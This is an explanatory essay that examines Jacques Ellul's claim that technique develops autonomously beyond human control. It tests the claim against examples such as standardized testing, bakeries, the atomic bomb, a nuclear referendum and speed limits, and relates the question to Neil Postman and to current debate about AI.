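# Is technology out of human control? Ellul, Postman and the debate over AI

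## What does it mean to call technology autonomous?

Autonomous technology is the idea that technology, taken as a whole, develops according to its own requirements, and that people adapt to it more than they direct it. Individual machines have owners, operators and off switches, but on this view no parliament, company or moral code governs the overall sequence of inventions, their spread, and the changes in work, schooling and government that come with them. The worry is older than the computer; in 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler imagined that machines would supplant people. The best-known modern statement of the idea comes from the French sociologist Jacques Ellul, who published *La Technique* in 1954. In *Technopoly* (1992), the American critic Neil Postman made a related case about the United States, using the title word for a culture that takes its purposes and authority from technology.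 People now ask much the same question about artificial intelligence.

In *The Technological Society*, the American edition of his book, Ellul (1964) wrote of the technical world he saw coming into being: "It is vanity to pretend it can be checked or guided."

### What Ellul meant by technique

Ellul's word *technique* is much wider than the English "technology". In a note to readers in the American edition, he defined it as "the totality of methods rationally arrived at and having absolute efficiency". The definition covers all human activity, and it judges efficiency by a society's stage of development, so a method has to be the best available at the time, not the best imaginable. He added that he did not mean machines, technology, or any one procedure for reaching a goal. "Rationally arrived at" separates technique from custom. A baker who kneads dough the way his father did follows custom,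 while a bakery that has timed and compared several ways of kneading, and kept the best, uses technique. Elwell (2026), in *Technique and Control*, a study of Ellul's sociology, divides the concept into physical technologies, formal organizations such as bureaucracies, and a goal-directed habit of mind.

Samuel Matlack's example of standardized testing in American public schools, from *Confronting the Technological Society* in The New Atlantis, shows why the definition has to be so wide. The scanner that reads the answer sheets is a machine, but the testing system also includes the laws that require the tests, the officials who administer them, the publishers who write them, the statisticians who analyse the results, and a way of teaching that aims to raise scores. If clerks marked the tests by hand, nearly all of this would remain. The system is a method of administration and teaching, and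 the scanner just makes it more convenient. Matlack argues that once the tests are in place, everyone concentrates on better ways of meeting the standard and stops asking what education is for.

Critics have attacked this breadth from the beginning. An early reviewer quoted in The New Atlantis complained that Ellul had defined technique so broadly that he was bound to lump all social development together within it. A sociologist added that nobody could falsify the thesis, because it was largely true by definition. The objection has some merit, because if every deliberate improvement in method counts as technique, we learn little from the statement that technique is everywhere. But the claim that nobody steers technique isn't true by definition, and whether anyone can test it depends on what "autonomous" means.

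### Three claims in one word

"Autonomous" comes from the Greek for living under one's own laws, and Ellul used it in nearly that sense, describing technique as "a reality in itself" with special laws of its own. Calling technique autonomous merges at least three separate claims.

- Earlier technical steps settle the later ones. What people invent next depends on what already exists, and hardly at all on what anyone wants.
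- Nobody can decline an efficient method. Once a method has outperformed its rivals, people, firms and states take it up whatever they would have preferred.
- Human ends come to fit the available means. People adopt a method to get something they want, and gradually come to want whatever the method delivers.

The school tests can illustrate each of them. Suppose machine scoring makes mass testing cheap, mass testing produces large amounts of data, and the data create a need for software to rank the schools. To believe that earlier steps settle later ones is to think that each of these stages made the next inevitable. A head teacher who dislikes the tests but gives them anyway, because the school would otherwise lose money and pupils, is unable to decline them. And if, twenty years later, parents mean high scores when they say "a good education", their ends have come to fit the means.

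One can hold any of these claims without the others. A historian might think that inventions arrive in a fixed order and also that communities can refuse them. An economist might think that competition forces every firm to adopt the best available method, but that luck and military budgets decide which methods people discover. A school with good alternatives might freely choose testing and still forget within a decade what it wanted the tests for. Each claim also needs different evidence. The order in which inventions appeared bears on whether earlier steps determine later ones. Cases in which people turned down an efficient method and managed well without it count against the claim that nobody can decline, but they don't bear on the claim about ends. To assess that claim, one needs to know what people wanted before and after a method arrived.

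Ellul held all three claims. Two of them correspond roughly to characteristics of modern technique that he listed, self-augmentation and automatism. The other, about ends, dominates his last chapter. He wrote that the aims of technology had been clear enough a century and a half earlier, but now "the purpose of our techniques fades out of sight". His extreme examples were the scientists isolated in the desert at Los Alamos and the would-be astronauts in their experimental camps, who gave up the comforts that technology was supposed to bring. These examples are weak evidence, because sailors and soldiers had always put up with discomfort for a goal, and the Los Alamos physicists had a very definite one, to build the atomic bomb.

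His other argument in the same chapter is harder to dismiss. He noted that some technicians had seen the problem and proposed to determine society's proper ends scientifically, through a numerical analysis of human needs. Ellul thought this would complete the process it was meant to correct, because such an analysis can include only needs that can be calculated and would exclude the rest of human life as a possible goal. A school does the same on a small scale when it defines its purpose by what its tests can score.

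None of the three claims implies that autonomous technology is bad. Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of the magazine *Wired*, also regards technology as autonomous. In *What Technology Wants* (2010), he compares it to a complex organism that often follows its own urges. The New Atlantis points out that Kelly seems to welcome this autonomy.

### Autonomous processes and autonomous machines

Engineers call a machine autonomous when it does its job without a person supervising each step, as an automatic pilot or a driverless car does. Ellul was describing the whole process by which a society invents, adopts and adjusts to its methods. Neither kind of autonomy implies the other. If a city can license driverless cars, confine them to certain streets or ban them, the cars are autonomous but the process is, at least on that point, under control. An office full of typewriters and filing cabinets contains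 nothing that can act unattended, but it may still be a clear example of what Ellul meant.

Ellul knew about self-correcting machines, and his last chapter quotes the French writer Pierre de Latil on the automatic pilot, in which a deviation from the course triggers the correction. Some of his contemporaries hoped that such devices, and the "thinking machines" then appearing, would help people master their technical surroundings. Ellul classed them as "techniques of the second degree, and nothing more", and he saw a device for managing earlier devices as just another addition to them.

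### Technological determinism

Critics often describe Ellul's position as technological determinism, as the historian Christopher Lasch did in 1970. The term can refer to two different views. One is that technology develops along a fixed course, whatever people would like. The other is that a society's tools and methods determine its shape, including its politics and beliefs. A person can hold either view without the other. Someone could regard the printing press as a lucky accident and still think that, once it existed, it was bound to remake European religion. Someone else could think that electric power was sure to arrive eventually, but that each country was free to decide what to do with it.

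The claim that earlier steps settle later ones is determinism about the course of development. The claim that nobody can decline an efficient method supports it by explaining why wishes and votes don't change that course. The claim about ends is a milder relative of determinism about society, because people's purposes might drift towards the available means without the means fixing everything else. Ellul seems committed to both kinds of determinism. He wrote that technique "elicits and conditions social, political, and economic change" and that it is the prime mover of all the rest. But he denied that he was trying to show that human beings are determined.

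### Weber, Mumford and Heidegger

Parts of Ellul's argument were familiar by 1954. The German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920) had described rationalization, in which calculation, written rules and trained specialists displace custom and personal loyalty. He thought bureaucracy beats older forms of administration for much the same reason that a machine beats handwork. Elwell places Ellul firmly in Weber's tradition and finds that he carried the theory further than anyone else. But Weber traced rationalization separately through law, religion and the economy, and hoped that strong political leaders might hold officials in check, whereas Ellul saw a single phenomenon and expected little from politicians. Lewis Mumford, an American historian and critic, argued in *Technics and Civilization* (1934) that the clock was the key machine of the industrial age, and that the monasteries' desire for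 regular hours had prepared the way for it. For Mumford, culture came first, and a different culture could have different machines. Ellul thought that all techniques shared one essence, which leaves no humane variety to choose. The German philosopher Martin Heidegger published "The Question Concerning Technology" in the same year as Ellul's book. He thought the essence of modern technology lay in how things appear to people, so that a river, for instance, appears as a supply of power. Like Ellul, he thought that technology played essentially the same role in the Soviet Union as in the United States. But Ellul wrote about institutions, populations and laws, and disliked Heidegger's abstract language. According to The New Atlantis, Ellul had not read Heidegger, having decided as early as 1934 that someone with Heidegger's political views could not help him.

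### The two authors and the American edition

Jacques Ellul (1912–1994) spent almost all his life in Bordeaux. His father was often out of work, and when Ellul read Karl Marx as a student in 1930, he felt he had found the explanation. He later rejected communism but kept Marx's ambition of identifying the one force that shapes a society, and came to think that technique had taken the place of capital. In the same years he became a Protestant, and from then on he wrote theology as well as sociology. The Vichy government, which collaborated with the German occupiers, dismissed him from his teaching post in 1940 for warning students not to go home to Alsace, which Germany had taken over. He spent the rest of the war raising sheep and helping Jewish families and resistance fighters reach safety, often with forged papers. After the war he served for less than a year on the Bordeaux city council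 and came away convinced that politicians are powerless against the bureaucracy, which may partly explain his confidence that politics does not govern technique. He taught the history and sociology of institutions at the University of Bordeaux until 1980.

Neil Postman (1931–2003) came to the subject from education. He taught at New York University for about four decades and founded its programme in media ecology, which studies media as environments that shape how people think. He wrote first about schools and then, in *Amusing Ourselves to Death* (1985), about what television had done to public debate. He wrote short, funny books for general readers. Ellul influenced him, and Postman's *The End of Education* makes an argument about schooling similar to the one about standardized tests.

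Ellul's *La Technique ou l'enjeu du siècle* ("technique, or the stake of the century") attracted almost no attention in France. John Wilkinson, who later translated it, could find only one review, in the London *Times*. The book reached American readers through the Center for the Study of Democratic Institutions in Santa Barbara, California, which was looking for European works on technology. Aldous Huxley, who wrote *Brave New World*, recommended it to the centre and told Wilkinson, his colleague at the University of California, about it. Elwell recounts that the centre and the sociologist Robert K. Merton then recommended it to the publisher Alfred A. Knopf.

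In March 1962, before the translation of Ellul's book appeared, the editors of the *Encyclopædia Britannica* sponsored a week-long conference on technology at Santa Barbara. Ellul did not attend, but he sent a long essay summarizing the book. The Jesuit scholar Walter Ong agreed with much of it but thought that Ellul had turned technology into a Frankenstein's monster. Robert Watson-Watt, a pioneer of radar, attributed the pessimism to an upbringing "mainly on a diet of printed paper".

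Knopf published the translation in 1964 as *The Technological Society*, a title that suggests a book about machines. The jacket text was more precise, warning that all this happens "not by design but by drift". In his introduction, Merton defended Ellul against the charge of writing a Luddite tract and described a civilization committed to "continually improved means to carelessly examined ends". The book had more influence in the United States than anywhere else. The philosopher Carl Mitcham credits Christian sociologists, who used it against racism and consumerism, and political activists, who used it during the Vietnam War to challenge the idea of American exceptionalism.

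## How did Ellul argue that technique directs itself?

Ellul argued for the autonomy of technique in the second chapter of *The Technological Society*. People have always had techniques, such as striking a flint to get a spark, but for most of history techniques had a modest place in their lives. As Heystee (2023) summarizes Ellul's account in *Jacques Ellul, AI, and the Autonomy of Technique*, people applied techniques in only a few areas, hardly tried to perfect them, and rarely passed them on to other peoples. A community could therefore fit its techniques to its own idea of a good life, more or less without noticing. Then, around 1800, five conditions coincided, by luck in Ellul's view: long technical experience, a growing population, a suitable economy, a society loose enough to reshape, and a clear intention to apply technique. He thought the process, once started, no longer needed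 the circumstances that had started it.

To support this, he described six characteristics of modern technique. He presented them as aspects of one thing, not as numbered premises, but in order they do form an argument:

1. When people have measured rival methods and found one to be the most efficient, they adopt it without any real choice (automatism).
2. Each method they adopt raises problems and opens possibilities that call for further methods, so techniques multiply with little decisive human intervention (self-augmentation).
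3. All these techniques form a single whole, and nobody can keep the good parts and discard the bad ones (monism).
4. Techniques in one field depend on techniques in others, so progress in industry, say, brings new methods of commerce, policing and town planning (the necessary linking of techniques).
5. Technique therefore spreads to every country and every part of life (universalism).
6. Nothing then remains outside technique that could govern it, whether economics, politics or morality (autonomy).

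Heystee points out that Ellul makes little effort to prove autonomy in the pages he devotes to it, because he takes it as evident from the other characteristics. His argument for autonomy therefore depends on those characteristics, mainly automatism and self-augmentation.

### Automatism

Ellul took "the one best way" as the formula of modern technique. He argued that once people have measured the results of two methods, they don't choose between them, just as they don't choose whether 4 is greater than 3. The person in charge reads off the answer and becomes "a device for recording effects and results obtained by various techniques". In one of his examples, surgeons become able to perform an operation that used to be impossible, and nobody deliberates about whether it should exist.

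The comparison with arithmetic works only if methods can be ranked on a single scale. Suppose one way of running a bakery yields 100 loaves an hour but breaks down every few days, and another yields 90 and hardly ever stops. Which is more efficient depends on whether the baker wants the highest output or the steadiest, and he can't settle that by calculation. Ellul himself mentioned manufacturers who had concentrated their plants as far as they could and then tried to break them up again, and others who accepted lower output because it was steadier. In his view they were still just improving the method. But somebody had to decide that steadiness mattered more than volume, and automatism should have ruled out that kind of decision.

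As Heystee explains the idea, a person's work is technical only to the extent that it involves no meaningful choice. This definition makes technical decisions automatic, but leaves open how many decisions are technical. A family that keeps its old stove because a grandmother was fond of it has not made a technical decision. Ellul therefore has to explain why such families should become rare, and his explanation is competition. He argued that someone who keeps traditional methods will lose to a rival with better ones, so to have a chance of winning they must give up their choice of methods and adopt the rival's.

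Armies and manufacturers are in roughly this position. The family with the stove isn't, because it has no competitors. Ellul thought social disapproval would exert some of the same pressure, and he noted the outcry against a trade union leader who had called productivity a scourge in times of recession. But disapproval is a much weaker pressure than the threat of defeat, and people often put up with it.

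### Self-augmentation and its two laws

Ellul argued that the adoption of one method leads to the adoption of another. His simplest example is the kitchen device that grinds up food waste and washes it down the drain. The waste ends up in rivers, where the bacteria that feed on it use up the oxygen. Towns downstream then need new ways of making the water drinkable, though nobody who bought a grinder was asking for them. In general, he wrote, technique "poses primarily technical problems which consequently can be resolved only by technique".

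In *The Technological System*, his 1977 sequel, Ellul extended the point to social policy. When technical change leaves many people powerless and on the margins because they are too young, too old or not skilled enough to keep up, governments set up social services to help them adjust. These services are also techniques, with their own specialists and methods. Ellul also drew on the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon, who argued that a technical object could keep improving for some time even if science stood still. Engineers learn from how the object runs and how people use it, and they develop each version from the last.

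The weak word in Ellul's general statement is "only". A town with a polluted river could forbid the grinders, or people could go back to putting their scraps in a bin. Ellul might have replied that a ban needs inspectors, fines and forms, which are techniques of administration. But then any response would confirm his claim, and the old complaint that his definition is too broad applies again. It's fairer to read him as saying that people who depend on a device would usually rather repair its effects than give it up, which is believable and allows for exceptions.

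Ellul's example from physics supports a different part of the claim, that it hardly matters who makes a discovery. He noted that in 1939 atomic research had reached the same point in several countries. No single physicist was indispensable, because others were close behind and their shared knowledge largely determined what they would find next. Ellul agreed that people do the work. He thought that almost everyone in a modern society tries to improve the methods of their own trade, and that progress comes from so many small improvements that no one contribution is decisive.

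He summed up self-augmentation in two laws:

- Within a given civilization, technical progress is irreversible.
- Technical progress tends to follow a geometric progression, not an arithmetic one. In other words, it grows by multiplication instead of addition.

Under Ellul's law of irreversibility, each invention leads to others, so that technical progress as a whole never stops or turns back. Individual tools can still disappear, as steam locomotives did when railways replaced them with diesel and electric ones, and Ellul allowed that techniques do disappear when an entire society collapses. The phrase "within a given civilization" could make the law impossible to refute, because if a people gave up a large part of its techniques and settled into another way of life, one could always declare that its old civilization had ended.

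Ellul justified the law of growth by arguing that techniques combine. The more techniques there are, the more combinations are possible, and these lead to discoveries almost without anyone intending them. The simplest combination is a pair. Each of *n* techniques can pair with *n* − 1 others, but this counts every pair twice, so there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Ten techniques give 45 pairs and twenty give 190, so doubling the number of techniques more than quadruples the number of pairs.

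| Techniques | Pairs | Combinations of two or more |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 26 |
| 10 | 45 | 1,013 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,048,555 |

Ellul was using the term "geometric progression" loosely. In a geometric progression, each number is the previous one multiplied by the same factor, as in 2, 4, 8, 16. But ten techniques make 45 pairs, and adding three more one at a time makes 55, 66 and then 78, so the factor falls from 1.22 to 1.20 to 1.18. The total roughly doubles with each new technique only if one also counts groups of three or more. Ellul was still right that the number of combinations grows faster than the number of techniques.

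Most possible combinations, such as a sewing machine and a submarine, don't produce a useful invention. Suppose that 9 of the 45 pairs are useful, or one in five. If the share has dropped to one in nineteen by the time there are 190 pairs, then 10 are useful. The number of possible combinations has more than quadrupled, but the number of useful ones has risen by only one.

Somebody also has to test the combinations. A team that needs a month for each pair would take just under four years to test 45 pairs and almost sixteen to test 190. So the law describes which inventions are possible, and how many of them people make also depends on how fast they can sort the good combinations from the bad. That speed depends on how many engineers a society trains and what it pays them to study, which are economic and political matters. Ellul admitted that particular fields sometimes stall, and Heystee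 reads him as treating these stalls as exceptions to a general acceleration.

### Monism, linking and universalism

Ellul denied that a society could pick out the good techniques as they multiply. He argued that techniques are so closely connected that nobody can remove one and leave the others unchanged, or keep one and remove its effects. He called this *unicité*, which his translator rendered as "monism". He also rejected the view that methods are neutral and everything depends on how people use them, because he thought a technique already is a way of using things. The effects that worried him come from people who use their techniques correctly. In his view, a man who runs over his neighbour on purpose isn't practising the technique of driving at all, so he can't be making a bad use of it.

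Ellul's main example was atomic energy. Many people wished that scientists had developed the power station without the bomb. Ellul answered that the bomb had to come first, because its technical problems came before those of industrial power, and he cited J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, in support. The order looks less necessary than he made it sound, because physicists in Chicago ran a controlled chain reaction in 1942, before anyone had a bomb, and the war strongly influenced what they worked on next.

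Ellul used the idea of linking to explain how techniques came to form a whole. Each new technique creates a need for others. In the eighteenth century, the flying shuttle let weavers work faster, which created a shortage of yarn. Inventors responded with spinning machines, which produced more yarn than weavers could handle, and the power loom followed. Ellul traced a similar chain through society. In Heystee's summary, more productive machines required new commercial methods, and mass production and consumption drew people into cities. The cities needed planning, as well as mass amusement to make life there tolerable, and schools had to train a workforce. Ellul even included the police, arguing that an economy striving for ever higher output can't easily support people who produce nothing, so the police have to find ways of putting them to work.

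Ellul used the term "universalism" to mean that such chains eventually spread technique to every country, and to every activity within each country. One of his examples was shipping, where ports all over the world had come to have much the same vessels, docks, railways and standards. He also pointed out that even artists need finance and telecommunications to produce and distribute their work.

All these examples show that techniques depend on one another, but monism is the stronger claim that nearly every technique depends on nearly every other. If each of twenty techniques needed only three of the others, removing one would on average disturb three and leave sixteen alone. A city can close a street to cars without much trouble, but Ellul wrote as though every case were like giving up electricity, which would stop the city's hospitals, lifts and water pumps.

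### Autonomy, from the police to the bakery

Ellul's idea of autonomy has a practical side and a moral one. On the practical side, he wrote that "neither economic nor political evolution conditions technical progress". To the objection that the state can step in, he replied that officials who intervene for sentimental or theoretical reasons will achieve nothing or do harm, and that if they intervene for reasons of political technique, one technique is merely combining with another. The second claim is true by definition, like some of his earlier ones. A government that banned a dangerous chemical and enforced the ban well would be using a technique, but it would still have changed what the chemical industry makes.

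Ellul held that technique "tolerates no judgment from without and accepts no limitations", and that it has become the judge of what is moral. Using the police as an example, he argued that an efficient force has to be a closed organization, free from outside considerations, and that its specialists care little whether an action is legal if it works. In the highest stage, the legislature itself makes the police independent of its control. One of the authorities he cited for this was Werner Best, a jurist who had helped run the Gestapo. The example shows what specialists may ask for when they think only of results. But a legislature has to agree to it, and most democratic ones have not, at least not on anything like the scale Best had in mind.

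Ellul admitted that bread was a harder case. He took the example from the historian Sigfried Giedion, who had studied the mechanization of baking. The early mechanized bakeries failed because dough contains living yeast and needed so many pauses and precautions that the big machines saved no time. Bakers then tried to change the bread to suit the machines, and they eventually succeeded because people's taste changed as well. Ellul conceded that technique cannot be autonomous with respect to physical and biological laws, but he thought that technicians tend to get round natural obstacles, either by replacing the living thing with a machine or by altering the living thing until it is no longer an obstacle.

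Ellul later described a similar pattern in the handling of information. He called data open when they concern unsettled questions, so that the people involved have to help work out what the data mean. Closed data concern a well-defined object, and anyone can code them and send them on instantly. Only closed data benefit fully from technical means, so the more people rely on those means, the more closed their data become, however sincerely they believe in participation. As in the bakery, the method stays roughly the same and the thing it handles changes.

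The bread is the chapter's best evidence that ends come to fit means, since people learned to like a loaf that none of them had asked for. It is much weaker evidence that nobody directs technique. Bakery owners decided to change the bread, presumably because they expected to profit, and they could succeed only if customers accepted it.

Ellul compared a person's role in technique to that of a slug dropped into a slot machine, because the slug starts the operation but takes no part in it. He argued that when designers cannot remove workers from a process, they adjust them to behave more like the equipment, and he gave factory hands and aeroplane pilots as examples.

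### Capitalism, the state and the bomb

Ellul's remarks on capitalism are hard to reconcile with this argument. In his pages on automatism, he described how capitalist firms hold technique back. They buy patents for new machines that they never build, and they can't replace their equipment as fast as inventors improve it because each machine has to earn back its cost first. He cited a Soviet writer who boasted that communism had removed this obstacle. Some fifty pages later, he denied that economic evolution conditions technical progress. But if owners can shelve a more efficient machine because it is unprofitable, people do not always adopt the most efficient method, and economics affects technical progress considerably.

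He replied in the later book that the economy can help or hinder technical progress but never determines or dominates it. On this view, economics affects the speed of progress but not its direction. But his own law of growth makes speed and direction hard to separate. Suppose engineers have ten promising techniques and investors pay for only the three most profitable. The next inventions will have to come from 3 possible pairs of techniques instead of 45, and a different choice of three would have produced different pairs. Merely by refusing to fund the other seven, investors would have changed the course of invention as well as its speed.

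Marxist critics held that capital decides which techniques people use. Ellul answered that the Soviet Union had the same technology as the West, with the same effects, so ownership could not be what mattered. His answer has some merit, but the two sides were also rivals in an arms race, and military competition might explain the resemblance at least as well as any inner law of technique. Ellul also believed that an economic system that resisted technical progress was bound to fail, and of the two systems, the Soviet one collapsed.

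In *The Technological System*, Ellul accepted that states interfere in technology and make decisions about it, and he did not deny that the American military-industrial complex existed. But he argued that political decisions originate with technicians. He added that a state is an organization for exercising power, so it can only decide in favour of whatever increases power. Politicians do sometimes overrule the technicians for purely political reasons, but he thought the result was "generally disastrous".

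The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas had argued that public investment, and therefore politics, directs technical progress. Some of the figures in Ellul's book seem to support Habermas, because the American government was then paying for 65 per cent of the country's basic research and the French government for 64 per cent. But Ellul concluded that a state that pays for research becomes a technical agent itself and has to follow the requirements of technical growth. Even so, a ministry that depends entirely on experts may have to choose between the experts on nuclear power and the experts on railways, and their expertise won't settle that choice. And if politicians can wreck a technical project, they have some power over it, though they may use it badly.

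The atomic bomb raises the same difficulty. The fact that several countries had reached the same stage in 1939 supports Ellul's argument only up to that year. By his own account, war and resources then decided which of them got the bomb. The state of physics can explain why a bomb had become possible and why more than one country was close to it, but it doesn't explain who built the bomb or when, and both matter. Without a war, it is far from certain that any government would have paid for one by 1945.

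Ellul also wrote, at odds with the rest of the chapter, that technical progress becomes automatic when people renounce control over it. This makes automatism conditional on people giving up control, which means they had some to give up and could perhaps keep it or take it back. He always denied being a fatalist, though he may have meant that people gave up control long ago, or that competition leaves them little alternative. On any of these readings, automatism is a claim about what people do rather than a law of technique.

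### Why Ellul wrote of technique as an agent

Ellul did not think of technique as a living being, though throughout the chapter he describes it as choosing, demanding, refusing and judging. In a footnote to the later book, he explained that when he writes that technology "wants" something, he is using "an accepted rhetorical shortcut" and not personifying anything. Technicians at all levels make the judgments, he wrote, but they have absorbed the ideology of technology so thoroughly that their judgments directly express the system, and one can therefore attribute them to the system.

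The same book contains a more ordinary explanation of why technicians think alike. Members of a profession built on a technology get their income, prestige and sense of purpose from it, so they defend themselves when they defend the technology. As a typical example of this attitude, Ellul reported that the Soviet professor Leonid Sedov had declared in 1963 that nothing could halt space research. Sedov had a personal stake in that research as president of the Soviet commission for interplanetary research.

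Heystee sees some merit in the shortcut because it vividly conveys what Ellul took to be the basic principle of modern society. Still, Heystee tries where possible to restate Ellul's claims with people as the subject, and concedes that this gets difficult towards the end, when the topic is autonomy.

Ellul's claim that technique tolerates no judgment from outside means roughly that engineers and managers do not accept a moral objection as a reason to stop, and that nobody with power over them makes them accept it. The first part is about attitudes, and one could check it by asking engineers. The second is about institutions, and it is false whenever an ethics committee turns down an experiment or a regulator keeps a drug off the market. By writing about technique instead of people, Ellul makes the two claims look like a single fact about the nature of technique.

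### What survives

Several of these problems arise because Ellul tried to derive so much from the idea of efficiency. *In and Out of Control*, a philosophical paper on self-augmenting technique, argues that his account of the essence of technique, which is based on efficiency, is incompatible with his account of the conditions under which technique becomes autonomous. Techniques can spread as Ellul described only if people can copy them from one context and use them in another, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed essence. The paper finds a more modest theory plausible, one that keeps the copying but drops the essence. On this theory, technical processes may still augment themselves and escape control, much as Ellul thought, but there are no grounds for saying that they prescribe a particular set of values.

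That seems right about the moral side of autonomy. A hospital and an arms manufacturer can use the same accounting methods, but neither can learn from its accounts what to aim for. A method is efficient only relative to a result someone wants. Giedion's bread example shows that methods can change what people want, sometimes a great deal, but not that all the changes go in one direction or that people come to want efficiency itself.

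A fair amount of Ellul's practical argument holds up. Existing techniques limit and suggest the next ones, as atomic research in 1939 illustrates. Rivals who agree on what counts as winning cannot easily decline a better method. Repairs to side effects have further side effects, and people who rely on a set of linked techniques lose something when they remove one. None of these points depends on his claim that economics and politics have no influence on technical progress, which his own pages contradict. Without that claim, his chapter describes a process that no single person, firm or government controls, but that money, war and law can speed up, slow down or redirect.

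Ellul would probably have objected that technicians now manage the money, the wars and the laws as well, and to a large extent they do. But technicians in a treasury, an army and a court have different goals, and the efficiency of their methods does not determine whose goals will prevail.

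## Did Ellul leave room for human control?

Many of Ellul's readers took him for a fatalist, someone who believes that things will turn out the same whatever people do. The second chapter of *The Technological Society* seems to support that reading, because if technique grows by two laws of its own and nothing outside can govern it, people can apparently only watch. Ellul answered the charge in a foreword to the 1964 American edition, but his answer also weakens the chapter's claims.

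### The foreword of 1964

Ellul replied that he was describing collective trends, not individual acts. He did not deny that people make decisions or have some inner freedom, but he thought these decisions cannot be seen when one looks at a society as a whole. Similarly, a traffic engineer can predict a jam on a certain motorway at eight on Monday morning, even though every driver in it could have stayed at home.

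Ellul added that he was offering a probability, not a law of nature, and he named three events that would prove him wrong. A general war could destroy technological society. A growing number of people could become aware of what technique was doing to their personal and spiritual lives, and decide to change its course. Or God could intervene, by redirecting history or changing human nature.

Of war, miracles and the awakening, only the awakening has much to do with human control. Because Ellul allowed for it, he was not a fatalist. His forecast was pessimistic, like that of a doctor who expects a heavy smoker to die of lung disease because he probably won't quit. A fatalist would say the smoker will die of it whether or not he quits.

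But it is hard to see how technique can be autonomous if its autonomy lasts only as long as people put up with it. When a rider falls asleep, nobody is steering the horse, but the rider could still wake up and take control. In the chapter on autonomy, Ellul makes the stronger claim that technique is not subject to any outside limits, and in the foreword he in effect withdraws it.

The weaker claim is still worth making. It implies that without a mass awakening, ordinary measures such as laws, elections and professional codes will not change the direction of technique. Researchers can test this by looking for cases where such measures did.

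### From a technological society to a technological system

In *The Technological System* (published in French in 1977 and in English in 1980), Ellul gave a reason to think that waking up might not be enough. He now thought that his idea of a technological society, formed twenty-five years earlier, was out of date because the separate techniques had joined up. Railways, post, telephones, air traffic, electricity supply and the armed forces had each developed step by step, without any long-term plan. Information now connected them, and Ellul called computers "the correlation factor in the technological system".

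One of Ellul's examples was air traffic, in which every aircraft has to stay in contact with more control centres than any staff could manage without computers. Another was paying civil servants. Each ministry used to pay its own staff, but he expected a single machine in a separate agency to pay them all. A ministry then couldn't easily change its procedures without disturbing those of the others.

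Ellul presented the computer as if it had appeared just when the technical organizations had grown too large and fast for people to coordinate. Elwell's *Technique and Control* instead traces it to the Allied armies' need for artillery calculations in the Second World War. The American Department of Defense later paid for the network that became the internet. Elwell finds that Ellul tends to play down such economic and governmental causes. They matter here because governments made the decisions that led to the device that was supposed to complete the system's independence.

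Ellul did not think the system had completely absorbed society. Mumford had written of a "megamachine", a society so thoroughly organized that people work in it like gears. Ellul replied that no society had ever functioned like that, and that his own was full of "short circuits, jammings, chaos" and had large areas that technique had not reached. In his view the system exists within society and draws on it, but the two are in tension, much as a machine depends on its natural surroundings and also damages them.

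Ellul thought that some people wanted a megamachine. In 1972 a Japanese institute proposed to run society by computer, starting with an experimental town of 100,000 people. Its planners meant to automate the hospitals, schools, factories and courts and then link them, so that decisions would result from the connections instead of anyone's judgment. The first stage was due in 1977, but Ellul noted that obstacles of money and method remained.

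### The wrong thing to fear

In the same book, Ellul scorned the idea of rebellious robots. In Jean-Luc Godard's film *Alphaville*, a computer rules a city, and in *2001: A Space Odyssey* a ship's computer turns on the crew. Ellul called such visions mythological and predicted that they would never come true. He also thought they did harm, because people who watch a monstrous imaginary technology and reject it feel vigilant, and then accept the real one, which is gentle and pleasant by comparison. He compared this to an army that stages a noisy attack on one side of a citadel while its men dig a mine under the other. He offered no evidence that audiences react this way, and a frightening film might just as well make people suspicious of a real device.

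Part of Ellul's confidence came from what computers could not do at the time. He reported that their translations were unintelligible, that chess-playing machines were still a fantasy, and that computers had not advanced mathematics by "even one jot". Computers now do all three well. This affects his claim that computers and people are not rivals, though not his account of how computers link techniques together. He based the claim partly on the idea that computers had taken on a job of coordination that no human had ever done, but they now also do many jobs that people have.

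### Why the system does not correct itself

Ellul argued that the technological system is very good at compensating for the problems it causes but has no way of correcting them at the source. Engineers call the second kind of response feedback when information about a result changes the process that produced it. If a room gets too hot, for example, opening a window compensates for the heat, while turning down the boiler in response to the temperature corrects it at the source.

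One of his examples was the cheap housing that French builders had been putting up for twenty years. It met the most economical technical standards, and everyone could see that it was disastrous for its residents, but changing it would have meant reopening a huge number of earlier decisions. He also mentioned the supersonic airliner Concorde and a waste incinerator at Pau, in south-western France, as projects whose backers pushed them through after the faults had become obvious.

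Ellul's explanation is that technical organizations collect data about their own performance, such as speed, cost and output. The damage often appears somewhere else, in family life or in a river, and some of it is hard to measure at all. For feedback to occur, someone has to notice the damage, describe it in a usable form, and take that information back to where the design began. Ellul admitted that computers could handle much of the data, but held that only people could connect the damage to the design.

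This is a large concession, because it makes the system depend on people for the one thing it lacks. But Ellul thought people were poorly placed to help. They live inside the system, owe their comforts to it, and have "no intellectual, moral, or spiritual reference point" from which to judge it. They can choose only among the things it offers. A consumer picks one of a hundred cars but has no say in the investments that determine which cars exist. Ellul compared this freedom to that of the German soldier at the start of the war, who was trained to show initiative but was not free to desert.

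Ellul can't have meant the remark about reference points quite literally, since he was judging the system himself. He mentioned biologists who called in 1974 and 1975 for a halt to some of their own research because they were worried about its consequences. These technicians had been trained in the system and depended on it for their careers, yet they still found a reason to stop. Ellul allowed that nobody is perfectly integrated into the system, and that may leave people enough independence to criticize it.

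The claim about choices is more specific, so it is easier to test. Ellul wrote that society never offers a choice between more electricity and fewer atomic risks. In November 1978, a year after his book came out, the Austrian government put almost exactly that choice to a referendum. It had already built a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf on the Danube, and voters decided by less than one percentage point not to let it open.

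One of Ellul's footnotes contains another test. German research from 1953 to 1969 found 37 per cent more fatal accidents on roads without a speed limit, for the same number of cars and kilometres. Ellul noted that a limit could save a thousand lives a year in France, but that experts who met in Paris in 1970 doubted the country would accept such an unpopular measure. France introduced general speed limits in 1973. Road deaths fell from their 1972 peak, though compulsory seat belts and higher petrol prices also helped.

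The limits were feedback by Ellul's own definition, because the French authorities responded to a harm that no car maker was counting by reducing one of its causes. They did this without a mass awakening. Ellul might have replied that the limits didn't change the car or the towns that people had built around it. That's true, but a thermostat also controls a boiler without changing it.

Ellul's argument that technology lacks feedback works better for harms that are difficult to count. Road deaths are counted, so a minister can compare one year with the next, but there is no similar count of loneliness in tower blocks, and builders may finish several more blocks before a sociologist has made the case. The lack of feedback is therefore better understood as a matter of degree. Correction is likely when the damage is visible and someone has the power to act on it, but slow or absent when the damage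 is diffuse.

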